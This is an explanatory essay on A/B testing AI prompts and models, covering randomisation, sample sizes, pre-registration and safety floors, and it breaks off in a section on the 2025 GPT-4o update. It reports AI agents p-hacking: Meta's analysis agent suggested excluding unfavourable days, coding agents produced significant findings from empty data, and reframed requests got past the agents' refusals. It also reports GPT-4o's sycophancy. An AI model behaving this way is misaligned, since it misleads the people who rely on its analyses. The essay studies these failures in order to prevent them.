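# A/B testing changes to AI models and prompts: pre-registration, safety floors and multiple comparisons

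## How an A/B test of an AI system works

An A/B test is an experiment on a live product. A company randomly assigns its users to two or more versions, called variants, and compares the results for each group. The version already in use is the control. Web companies have long used A/B tests to choose page designs and search rankings. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer report in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022) that the larger ones start over a hundred experimental treatments every business day. Companies that run AI products now use A/B tests for changes to the model, its settings and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer places before every conversation.

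Meta's *A/B testing Llama in production*, a guide for developers who build on Llama models, gives a typical example. A support chatbot has a one-line prompt that describes it as a helpful customer support agent. The proposed replacement tells it to use a professional, empathetic tone, acknowledge the customer's problem, give a step-by-step solution, and then ask whether it worked. Suppose the chatbot now solves the first problem for 60% of users without passing them to a human (the figure is invented), and the company running it wants to know whether the longer prompt would raise that share.

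### Why random assignment shows cause

If the company switched everyone to the new prompt on Monday and compared this week with last week, other differences between the weeks could distort the result. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers school exercises with an AI tutor called Khanmigo, saw its main learning measures improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a change in who was using the platform, since teachers require students to use it in term time but mostly motivated students use it in the holidays. A new prompt launched in late November would have looked like a success whatever its effect. Letting users opt in would also bias the comparison, because people who volunteer for a new version differ from people who don't.

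Random assignment avoids this problem. Each user has two possible outcomes, one under the old prompt, $Y(0)$, and one under the new, $Y(1)$, but the company can observe only one of them. It wants to know the average of $Y(1)-Y(0)$ over all users. If it assigns each user to a prompt by coin toss, the users on the new prompt are a random sample of all users, so their average outcome estimates the average of $Y(1)$. The control group's average likewise estimates the average of $Y(0)$, and the difference between the two estimates the average effect of the new prompt. The company doesn't have to list the ways in which users differ, because the coin toss is unrelated to all of them, and both groups experience the same holidays and outages. Apart from the effect of the prompt, the groups differ only by chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large those differences are likely to be.

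Each unit's outcome must also depend only on the version assigned to that unit, not on the versions assigned to other units, and this condition matters a good deal for AI.

The "coin" is usually a hash function, a fixed calculation whose output looks random. The software feeds in a stable identifier such as the account number and picks the variant from the result. The same user then gets the same version on every visit, which is necessary for trustworthy results, according to Meta's guide.

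### Reading the result

Say the company puts 38,400 users in each group, and the chatbot solves the problem for 60% of the control group and 61% of the other. The effect estimate is the difference, one percentage point. A different set of users would have produced a slightly different figure, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{38{,}400}+\frac{0.61\times0.39}{38{,}400}}\approx0.0035$$

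The standard error is 0.35 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from roughly 0.3 to 1.7 points. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that over many repeated experiments, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect.

Some tests produce much wider intervals than others. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) tested an automated support system on about 15,500 customers per group and found that it cut operators' active time per customer by 39%, with an interval from 35% to 42%. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test of another support assistant with about 1,300 users per group. The estimated gain in problems solved without a human was 5.1 points, with an interval from −2 to +12,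 so the result is also compatible with a small loss.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the new prompt had no effect. In the example it is about 0.005. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which in practice is the same as a 95% interval that excludes zero. Readers can therefore use the interval to check a claim of significance. Udeshi and colleagues list a 3.37% rise in correct answers as significant, but the margin is 3.79% either way, so the interval includes zero and the result isn't significant by the usual standard.

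Meta's guide explains $p<0.05$ as a less than 5% probability that the result is due to luck. This is a very common mistake, and Kohavi and colleagues cite examples from software vendors and textbooks. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the change has no effect. The probability that a significant result is due to luck also depends on how often such changes work. Kohavi and colleagues cite success rates of about 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 changes tested are real improvements, and tests with an 80% chance of detecting each one will find 80. Of the 900 changes that do nothing, 2.5%, or 22 to 23, will look significantly better by chance. So about 22% of the significant improvements are false.

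A false positive is finding an effect where none exists. The 5% threshold limits the probability of a false positive to 5% for a single comparison, so a test with many metrics or variants needs a correction. A false negative is missing a real effect. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test can detect with the chosen power, usually 80%.

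### How many users

These definitions lead directly to a sample size. For significance, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect is $d$, the observed difference scatters around $d$, and in 80% of experiments it lands above $d-0.84\,SE$. Setting the two equal gives $d=2.8\,SE$. With $n$ users in each group, or arm, and a baseline rate $p$, the standard error is about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives a multiplier of 15.7, which practitioners round up:

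$$n=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Detecting a one-point change from a 60% resolution rate takes $n=16\times0.24/0.0001=38{,}400$ users per arm, or 76,800 in all. The formula divides by $d^2$, so detecting a half-point change takes 153,600 users per arm, while a five-point change takes 1,536.

The minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest observed difference that would be significant, though the two are easy to confuse. With 38,400 users per arm, an observed difference of 0.7 points is enough to be significant. But if the true effect were 0.7 points, the test would produce a significant result only about half the time.

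Plans also go wrong when it is unclear whether a "10% improvement" is relative or absolute. Kohavi and colleagues examine a published web test in which 3 of 82 visitors converted on the old page and 12 of 75 on the new one, advertised as a 337% increase with a p-value of 0.009. A 10% relative improvement on the 3.7% baseline is 0.37 points, and detecting it takes 41,642 visitors per variant. The test had about 3% power to detect that improvement, and Kohavi and colleagues rightly disbelieve the advertised result.

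### Offline evaluations, shadow tests and canary releases

Companies usually test a variant offline first, which is cheaper. An offline evaluation runs the variant on a stored set of inputs and scores the outputs. It is quick and exposes no users to bad answers, but it doesn't measure how users react. For example, one of Khan Academy's primary metrics is whether a student who has used the tutor gets the next question right unaided, which stored conversations can't show. Its offline sets were also small, with about a hundred cases. Scores soon passed 80%, and the confidence intervals were then too wide to show further gains. The developers now use offline evaluation to check that a change is fit to show students, and live experiments to find out whether it helps.

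Offline and live results can conflict. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared models inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users' satisfaction with it was 7.8% lower. (The breakdown by type of task is less reliable, with as few as 35 ratings in a batch.) The results can also agree. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, replaying stored conversations had shown fewer handovers to human staff, and the live test did too. Handovers fell from 5.60% to 3.08% of responses, and unprompted offers of a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. Those figures count what the assistant does, which a replay can largely reproduce. The live result for problems solved, which depends much more on the user, was uncertain.

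In a shadow test, the system sends a copy of each live request to the new variant and records its answer, but users see only the control's answer. This gives realistic inputs and accurate figures for speed and cost, but it doesn't show how users would react to the variant. From the second turn onward, the user is replying to the control, so the variant has to continue a conversation it might never have produced.

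A canary release exposes a small share of users to a change, to catch faults before they reach everyone. Meta suggests starting with 1–5% of traffic and raising the share in steps if nothing breaks. A canary is usually far too small to serve as an A/B test. With 1,000 users on the new prompt and 99,000 on the old, the smallest change in a 60% resolution rate that the company could reliably detect is about 4.4 percentage points, so it would notice a broken release but not a slightly worse prompt.

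### What is different about AI changes

Unlike a new button, which affects only the people who notice it, a new line in a system prompt can alter every answer. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding tool, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of evaluations, run after users complained, showed that the instruction had reduced code quality, with one evaluation falling by 3%. The company withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

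In a similar example from a live test, Khan Academy's developers trimmed the guidance that one component passes to the tutor, mainly to make replies faster. Replies started about 8% sooner, but the developers would have missed other changes if they had recorded only speed. The tutor gave away final answers 85.5% less often, conversations grew longer, and a measure of how actively students think fell by 18%.

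The second peculiarity is that the same model, given the same input, can produce different outputs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each coding agent with identical settings. Scores varied even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next word, and the paper warns that a three-point gain on a single run may be pure chance. Part of the reason is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load, according to an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quoted in Willison (2025). This variation is a serious problem for offline evaluations on a few dozen tasks. It matters less in a live test, because a yes-or-no outcome has variance $p(1-p)$ whether the variation comes from the users or from the model, and the sample-size formula already includes that variance.

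Memory can also carry a prompt's effects into later conversations. ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories and files to shape later answers, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A prompt that gets people to share more personal detail this week changes the information the model has about them next week. Statisticians call this delayed influence a carry-over effect, and *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) notes that traditional methods typically assume there is none.

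### Users, conversations or requests

The company must choose what to assign at random, and it usually assigns users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), on Microsoft's coding assistant, describes selecting a small fraction of eligible VS Code users and dividing them equally between conditions. The analysis then reduces almost every metric to one value per user. Assigning by user keeps any effects that carry over between sessions within the same condition, so the test measures something close to the effect of a full launch.

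Khan Academy mostly assigns versions by conversation, or "thread", to "maximize independent data points". A student may get version A in one thread and version B in the next. It assigns by user only for large changes to the interface. Assigning by thread suits the team's fast pace of testing. A typical experiment lasts one or two weeks, and the team ran more than 40 in five months.

Conversations with the same person resemble one another, so under user assignment five conversations from one user carry less information than five from different users. The standard correction multiplies the required number of conversations by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of conversations per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m=5$ and an assumed $\rho=0.2$, the factor is 1.8. If the support company measured resolution per conversation, it would need 27,648 users under user assignment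 but 15,360 under conversation assignment, because each person's habits would then affect both arms and largely cancel out.

When a test assigns prompts by conversation, the effects of one prompt can carry over into later conversations in either arm. Suppose the new prompt raises resolution by one point in the current conversation, and by another point in later ones because users have learnt to describe their problems better. A full launch would eventually raise resolution by two points. In the test, half of everyone's earlier conversations used the new prompt, so both arms gain half a point from carry-over and the measured difference is only one point. The test would miss a harm that builds up with repeated exposure in the same way. This matters for a tutor, whose purpose is to change what the student can do next time. The risk is smaller where people seldom return. OpenHands also assigned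 by conversation, and only 12.75% of its users left ratings in more than one session.

Correlation does little harm to a conversation-level test if nothing carries over and everyone responds to the change alike. If people respond differently, a minority of heavy users can supply most of the threads, and an interval that counts every thread as independent is too narrow as a statement about students in general. The worst combination is to assign by user and then analyse by conversation as though each were independent. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, simulated a test whose size came from the formula for independent sessions. False positives rose to 11.4% instead of the intended 5%. Their remedy is to total each user's sessions $N$ and successes $S$ and replace $p(1-p)$ in the simple formula with

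$$h=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S-RN)}{\bar N^{2}}$$

Here $R$ is the success rate over all sessions, $\bar N$ is the average number of sessions per user, and Var is the variance across users. The quantity $S-RN$ is how many more or fewer successes a user had than expected at the overall rate. The formula gives the number of users per arm. In their worked example, the proper calculation gives 949 users with about 3,986 sessions, while the naive one gives 1,440 sessions.

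Meta's guide contains this error. Its test assigns variants by user, but its sample-size calculator counts interactions. The calculator gives 1,873 interactions per variant to detect a rise from 76% to 79.8%, which takes two days at 2,000 interactions a day. If users averaged five interactions each, that would be about 375 users per variant.

Assignment by request is the most fine-grained option, and it makes sense where requests are unrelated or the system cannot recognise a returning user. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) describes an advertising system that assigns by hashed identifier where one exists and by individual request for people who have opted out of tracking. In a chatbot, assignment by request would mix both prompts within one conversation, so one version's answers would depend on what the other had said earlier. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*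 (2026) recommends randomising single turns to researchers who want the effect of a particular message, such as an uncivil one, at a given point in an exchange. A company deciding whether to launch a prompt wants the effect of using it throughout a conversation.

### Checking that the assignment worked

Before looking at the resolution rates, analysts check how many users ended up in each arm. A sample ratio mismatch is a difference between the planned and observed splits that is too large to be due to chance. The usual check is a chi-square test, which sums (observed − expected)² / expected over the arms.

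*MATRI* (2026), on a maternal health assistant, reports 14,961 users in one arm and 15,038 in the other under a planned 1:1 split. The expected count is 14,999.5 per arm, so the chi-squared statistic is $2\times38.5^2/14{,}999.5\approx0.20$ and the p-value is about 0.66, which gives no sign of a mismatch. If the counts had been 14,650 and 15,349, the split would still look harmless, at 48.8% to 51.2%, but the p-value would be about 0.00005. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* treats a p-value below 0.0005 as a mismatch, and the company's platform withholds an experiment's results until it passes this check. About 6% of Microsoft's tests had a mismatch.

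Missing users matter because they are rarely typical. When the news site MSN increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16, engagement appeared to fall, but the user counts did not match. Some users had engaged so heavily with the longer version that a filter had classified them as bots and removed them. Once the team fixed this, the result reversed. A chatbot test could have the opposite bias. If the log records users only after their first complete answer, it will omit the most impatient users of a slower model, and the model will look better than it is.

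The check has to count the unit that was randomly assigned. When Khan Academy assigns by thread, it compares the number of threads in each group. With assignment by user, that comparison would mislead, because a better tutor may well attract more conversations per student. Khan Academy should then count students, including those who never wrote a message. *MATRI* kept such users in its analysis, with zero engagement.

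Two groups of equal size can still differ, because a fault can remove different kinds of people from each in equal numbers. Borovkov and colleagues therefore also compared their groups on data from before the experiment, including traffic, escalation rate and operator time, and found no material differences.

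## What to fix before the test begins

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the company still has to decide what to compare. The support company could count problems solved, handovers to staff or repeat contacts, over one week or three, among all customers or only new ones. If it decides after seeing the results, it can often find a comparison that favours the new prompt. Pre-registration prevents this, or at least exposes it, by creating a dated record of the hypothesis, metrics, sample, duration, analysis and decision rule before anyone has seen results. The decision rule states which results lead to launch, rejection or a further test.

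### The contents of a plan

A plan names a primary metric, which the new prompt must improve before the company launches it. It also names guardrail metrics, which need not improve but must not worsen by more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Here are two invented plans for the longer support prompt.

| Item | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis and direction | The new prompt will improve the experience | The new prompt will raise the share of users whose first problem the chatbot solves, from 60% to at least 61% |
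| Versions | Old prompt against new prompt | Prompt files 14 and 15, on the same dated model release, with the same temperature, tools and help articles, all frozen until the test ends |
| Eligible users | Some of our customers | Signed-in customers who open the chat in English during the test, split 50:50 by account number |
| Primary metric | Resolution and engagement | Share of assigned users whose first problem closes with no handover and no repeat contact within 72 hours; users who give up count as unsolved |
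| Guardrails and margins | No big increase in complaints | Complaints, now from 2% of users, rise by less than 0.3 points, judged by the upper end of the 95% interval |
| Sample size | Enough for significance | 38,400 users per arm, for 80% power to detect a one-point rise |
| Duration | About two weeks | 14 full days from a stated Monday, at 5,500 eligible users a day, plus three days to count repeat contacts |
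| Exclusions | Remove bad data | Staff accounts and known bots, from a list made before the start; no days |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the result is clear | No early stop for success; stop for harm only if an alarm named in the plan goes off |
| Analysis | Standard analysis | Difference in shares, one value per user, everyone kept in the assigned arm, run from a saved script once the user counts pass the mismatch check |
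| Decision rule | Launch if the results look good | Launch if the whole 95% interval for the primary metric is above zero and the guardrail holds; otherwise keep the old prompt. A retest needs a new plan |

A team that hasn't decided beforehand whether a rise or a fall in a metric counts as an improvement can call either one a success. The direction may seem too obvious to write down, but longer conversations, for example, may mean that customers like the chatbot or that it keeps misunderstanding them.

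The entry on versions has to specify the exact model version as well as the prompt, because a provider may update the model behind a general name such as "latest" partway through the test. Both arms would get the update on the same day, so the comparison would stay fair, but the result would be an average over two models, one of which is no longer in use.

A margin is also much stricter than the usual promise of "no significant increase". Suppose complaints rise from 2% to 3% in a test with 1,000 users per arm. The p-value is about 0.15, so the increase isn't significant and the prompt could launch under the vague plan. But the confidence interval for the increase extends to 2.4 points, far beyond the 0.3-point margin, so the prompt couldn't launch under the usable plan. With 38,400 users per arm, a prompt that leaves complaints unchanged would pass about 84% of the time.

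The plan needs a decision rule as well as an analysis, because an analyst can change the verdict without changing the estimates if nobody has written down which results count as success. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared 20 runs of each coding agent under a neutral prompt with 20 under a prompt to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 under the neutral prompt. OpenAI's Codex did not respond in the same way, and its share of significant positive results fell from 15.8% to 5.0%.

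### Why the choices have to come first

The case for pre-registration is that analysts have many defensible ways to analyse the same data, and if they choose after seeing the results, their choices tend to favour the result they hoped for. P-values and confidence intervals are correct only if the choice did not depend on the results. A company that wants an actual error rate of 5% therefore has to choose its analysis before seeing the results.

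The vague plan leaves the analyst many choices. They could measure resolution or engagement for all, new or returning customers, after 12, 14 or 16 days, with or without days that somebody considers unusual. That makes 36 analyses, and none is absurd. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. The agents' methods differed substantially. For example, some measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares. Human analysts differ too. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had research teams use the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for welfare programmes, and the estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects.

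Analysts' choices may favour the result they hope for. *False-positive psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), the classic reference, argues that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data allows researchers to present anything as significant. Trying different analyses, exclusions or time periods until the p-value falls below 0.05 is usually called p-hacking, and it can happen without bad faith. A later study of the immigration exercise, by Borjas and Breznau (2026), found that teams' estimates correlated strongly with their own views on immigration policy. The correlation doesn't show at what point in the work those views took effect.

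Experiments on AI agents can be more direct, because researchers can give an agent data with no effects in it and see what it reports. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, after six and twelve months. They asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the regression details. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

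If the 18 measurements were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in about 60% of datasets. GPT-6-Luna reached 98%, which implies that it also searched through subgroups and regression details. Since this was a randomised trial, the result carries over to A/B tests fairly well, though a company's analyst isn't usually asked for something compelling. On data from a famous minimum-wage study, AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound. Even so, the agents picked each of the main analysis options at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result.

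The remaining step is about the 5% limit on false positives, which holds for an analysis fixed in advance but not for one picked because of its result. One of the models in *Inference After Coding Agents* makes the difference easy to calculate. An analyst tests six independent outcomes, none with a real effect, then reports the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The probability of reporting a false positive is

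$$0.2\times0.05+0.8\times\left(1-0.95^{6}\right)\approx0.22$$

Each of the six tests is valid on its own, but the reported result is false more than four times as often as its p-value suggests. The simulated trials confirm this. Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs unchanged on new data with no effects. The programs rejected the null hypothesis between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The false positives came from choosing among valid methods after seeing the data.

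An analysis fixed in advance also distinguishes real effects from chance far better than one the agent chooses itself. In further simulations where the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a prespecified test of employment found the effect 79% of the time. Such a test is about 16 times as likely to give a significant result when the effect exists as when it doesn't. When GPT-6-Luna chose the analysis, it reported a significant result in 100% of these datasets and in 98% of datasets with no effect, so a significant result from the agent is almost no evidence of a real effect.

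### AI agents as analysts

An AI agent makes p-hacking easier, because a search that used to take an analyst days now takes minutes. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Meta gave its staff such an agent. The ABTest Agent retrieves, checks and diagnoses A/B test results. Staff talk to it or schedule a prompt, such as a request for a report every morning, and they still make the launch decision.

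In this design, the language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, and ordinary code computes every number in the tables and figures. The agent has 97 "skills", which are instructions for combining tools for a given purpose, and 52 of them help establish whether a result is trustworthy, for example by checking the assignment of users or tracing a fault. Its tools reject malformed requests, such as those with dates outside the experiment's lifetime, and the system prompt requires a data-integrity check on every request for results. A template blocks any formal report that has an empty section or a table that can't be traced to a tool's output. The agent's answers improved when the developers restricted its reference material to documents vetted by experts, because the company's wider documentation was partly outdated and contradictory.

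The agent seems to have handled routine work well. Fetching results makes up 45% of requests. In one investigation, the agent took ten minutes to discover that a metric was counted twice on days when experiment versions rotated, a problem that would otherwise have stayed open for a day. It did worse without a template to constrain it. When Meta had it draft answers on an internal forum, the share of answers that an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) marked correct dropped meaningfully.

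In "a number of sessions", however, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Users also asked for it outright, and occasionally got it. One user asked whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the treatment group's result was significant. Another pointed out that the result would become significant without a certain date, and asked the agent to look for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date".

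The safeguards don't prevent this, because the code correctly computes the result for whichever dates the user picks. A 28-day test contains 22 different seven-day periods. Even if the user looks only at the four separate weeks, and their results are independent, there is an 18.5% chance that at least one is significant when the change does nothing. Removing a day is almost as effective at producing a significant result. In a 14-day test with equal traffic each day, dropping the worst day typically lowers a p-value from 0.12 to 0.05.

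Meta now audits completed sessions for requests and proposals to search across metrics or time windows for significance, exclude data after the fact, or extend a running test once somebody has seen its results. The audit is sensible, but it happens after the user already has the answer. A user can also export the data, as 8% of requests do, and continue the search elsewhere. Daley and colleagues show that p-hacking occurs in a large company with a carefully built agent, but they don't report how many sessions involved it, how many launches it affected, or how much of it the audit catches.

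Companies can't rely on models to refuse to p-hack. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether coding agents would p-hack on request. According to Daley and colleagues' summary, reframing the request, much as Meta's users did, got around the agents' refusals. Newer models may resist that trick. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated another 2026 study, 13 of 18 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents told to adopt an anti-immigration persona found significant negative effects of immigration. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the personas no longer produced matching results. But those two models found significant effects in 74% and 98% of the empty datasets, after a request with no trick in it. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks" and showed no sign of selecting by significance.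 Whether a model p-hacks evidently depends on the task, so good behaviour on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

Agents often try to correct for their own searching by raising the p-value according to how many tests they ran. This doesn't repair the result, because the count depends on the data. On subsamples of the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests. In the simulated trials, agents never returned the corrected p-value as their single finding.

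*Inference After Coding Agents* offers a better correction for analyses that had no plan. The method reruns the agent on random subsets of the data and divides how often the agent picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable by how often it picks that analysis overall. It then multiplies the p-value by this ratio, $\lambda$. For GPT-6-Luna's minimum-wage result, $\lambda$ was 1.72 and the p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043. The method reduced false positives in the simulated trials to about 5%, but it found the 6.2-point employment effect only 49.5% of the time, compared with 79% for the test specified in advance. It also works only if the prompt doesn't depend on the data. The user who asked Meta's agent to justify removing a date had already seen the results, so the method would not apply in that case.

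### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

In a confirmatory analysis, the company tests a hypothesis using a method, both of which it chose before seeing the data. An exploratory analysis searches the data for patterns, and its p-values don't have their usual meaning. Meta's audit applies this distinction. Someone debugging a test may examine any of the data, but a launch decision should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration set before the test began.

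In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes asking Claude Code whether a dataset on 100 people held any interesting patterns. Claude Code compared every pair of variables and reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month, with a p-value of 0.019. That result would deserve attention if it came from a single planned test. But across 50 independent comparisons, there is about a 62% chance of getting at least one p-value that low even if none of the variables are related.

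A publication can include both registered and exploratory analyses if it labels them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 experienced analysts worked with an AI agent. For each decision, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. In the registered analysis, the agent's preference raised the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points, and participants followed it 86% of the time. The abstract labels as exploratory the further finding that the agent's preferences on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations.

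Only 15% of the participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. If a company lets an agent draft its test plans, a manager's approval is probably a weaker check than it looks. Registration would still stop the agent from choosing a metric based on the results, but the metric might be the agent's choice rather than the manager's.

### Internal records and public registries

Most product tests are confidential, so the plan will usually be an internal record, such as a version-controlled file or a locked form on the experiment platform. Colleagues and auditors with access can compare the plan with the final analysis, and the access logs may show whether anyone opened the results before the plan's date. Outsiders can't make these checks, so when a company announces that a new model solves more customers' problems, readers don't know whether that was the planned metric or the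 one that looked best out of ten.

A public registry stores the plan with a date that the company can't alter. Outsiders can then check whether the announced metric, sample size and duration match the plan, and whether the company has left any registered tests unreported. They still can't see the data, tests that the company never registered, or whether anyone looked at early results before registering.

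A company that wants to keep its test plans secret at first could publish a cryptographic hash of each plan, a short code computed from the file, and release the file later. Anyone could then recompute the code and confirm that the plan existed when the hash was published. This is a suggestion, not an established practice among AI companies. The company would also need to provide a complete list of its tests, since it could otherwise file twenty plans and reveal only the one that worked.

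### Objections

A team can reuse most of a registered plan for its next test. This matters for a team that tests as often as Khan Academy's, because a long form for each experiment would be a burden. Most entries in the support company's plan, including the eligible users, exclusions and analysis script, would be the same for its next prompt. The team would mainly have to write the hypothesis, the versions and the sample size, which it needs anyway to run the test. A fixed script is also easy to delegate. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code reran the analyses of 54 published papers and got 93.4% of the tasks right, with little variation between runs.

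The worry that a plan blocks learning from surprises is more convincing, because the data sometimes do show that the plan was wrong. Meta's double-counted metric and MSN's faulty bot filter needed correcting regardless of the registered plan. These corrections differ from p-hacking in the order of events. MSN's team first saw a problem in the user counts, which don't depend on whether the change worked. Meta's user started from the desired result and then asked for a reason. A plan can therefore allow dated amendments, provided that each one includes the evidence for the fault, records which results the team had already seen, and applies the correction to both arms. The company should report the result with and without the correction.

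Surprising patterns, unlike faults, need a new test. Suppose the longer prompt has no overall effect but seems to raise resolution by three points among mobile users. The largest of several subgroup effects is usually an overestimate, so the company might plan the new test to detect half of it, or 1.5 points. That takes about 17,100 mobile users per arm, which is less than two weeks of traffic if half of the 5,500 daily users are on mobile.

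Exploratory analysis can also show how much the result depends on the details of the plan. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, points out that Claude Code has made it trivial to run a multiverse analysis, which repeats a study's analysis under every reasonable set of choices. If the new prompt wins under the registered analysis but loses under most of the others, the company has good reason to repeat the test before launch.

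A team can ignore its plan, so the experiment platform has to help enforce it. A gate like Microsoft's check on user counts or Meta's report template could block a launch report unless its metrics, dates and exclusions match the registered ones, although Meta doesn't describe using its template this way.

The best evidence that fixing the analysis changes results comes from comparing, in the simulated trials, agents that could choose their analysis with programs that were already fixed. That experiment tested software. It didn't measure how requiring plans affects a company's launch decisions, or whether an agent would keep to a plan. Gunsilius and colleagues also ran agents on data from three published economics experiments. All three had registered plans, but the researchers withheld them from the agents because they expected the plans to obstruct the behaviour they wanted to study.

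## A minimum level of safety for every variant

A company can follow its registered plan exactly and still launch something harmful. The support company's plan limits how far complaints may rise above their level under the old prompt. If the old prompt gives dangerous advice, a new prompt that gives the same advice will pass. A safety floor prevents this by setting an absolute minimum of safety that every variant, including the control, must meet.

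Companies usually measure safety by counting failures, so in practice a floor is a maximum harm rate. Suppose the support company sells gas boilers, and some customers write to say that they smell gas. The chatbot should tell them to leave the house and call the emergency line. An unsafe answer might tell them to relight the boiler. The company could set a floor (the figure is invented) under which at most 1% of these messages get an unsafe answer. If $h_k(v)$ is the rate of harm $k$ under version $v$, and $H_k$ is the limit for that harm, the floor is

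$$h_k(v)\le H_k\quad\text{for every harm }k\text{ and every version }v$$

The limit doesn't depend on the other versions in the test, or on how many problems any of them solves. It also applies to the control, because most customers are using that version. A customer who relights a boiler in a gas-filled kitchen is in the same danger whether the advice came from the old prompt or the new one.

### Guardrails, averages and weighted scores

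A guardrail metric limits how much worse a variant can be than the control, while a floor limits how bad it can be regardless of the control. The table applies both to the boiler company, with a guardrail margin of 0.3 points. It assumes that the company knows the true rates, though proving from limited data that a rate is below 1% is hard.

| Unsafe answers, old prompt | Unsafe answers, new prompt | Guardrail: at most 0.3 points worse | Floor: at most 1% |
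|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.6% | Pass | Both prompts pass |
| 0.4% | 0.8% | Fail | Both prompts pass |
| 0.9% | 1.1% | Pass | New prompt fails |
| 1.5% | 1.3% | Pass | Both prompts fail |

A new prompt that lowers the rate from 1.5% to 1.3% is an improvement but still unsafe. The company needs the guardrail too, because the floor alone would allow a new prompt that doubles the rate from 0.4% to 0.8%.

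An average safety score can hide a serious failure. Suppose one version answers safely 99.0% of the time in each of ten risk categories. Another answers safely 99.8% of the time in nine of them, but only 92% of the time in conversations about suicide. The second version's average is slightly higher, at 99.02%, even though it fails eight times as often in conversations about suicide. A company therefore needs a separate floor for each serious harm.

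A weighted trade-off multiplies each benefit and harm by a chosen weight, subtracts the harms from the benefits, and favours the version with the highest total. A large enough gain in problems solved can then outweigh a rise in unsafe answers. With a safety floor, the company removes every version that fails to meet it before comparing the rest. It has to do this before the A/B test as well as before the launch, because the test exposes real customers to each variant.

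### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions.

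OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small changes to the training separately and then combining them. During training, the model's answers receive scores, called reward signals, and the kinds of answer that score highly become more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because changes that each pass a safety floor can fail it once combined, a company has to apply the floor to the finished combination.

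OpenAI lists its checks in the following order:

1. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
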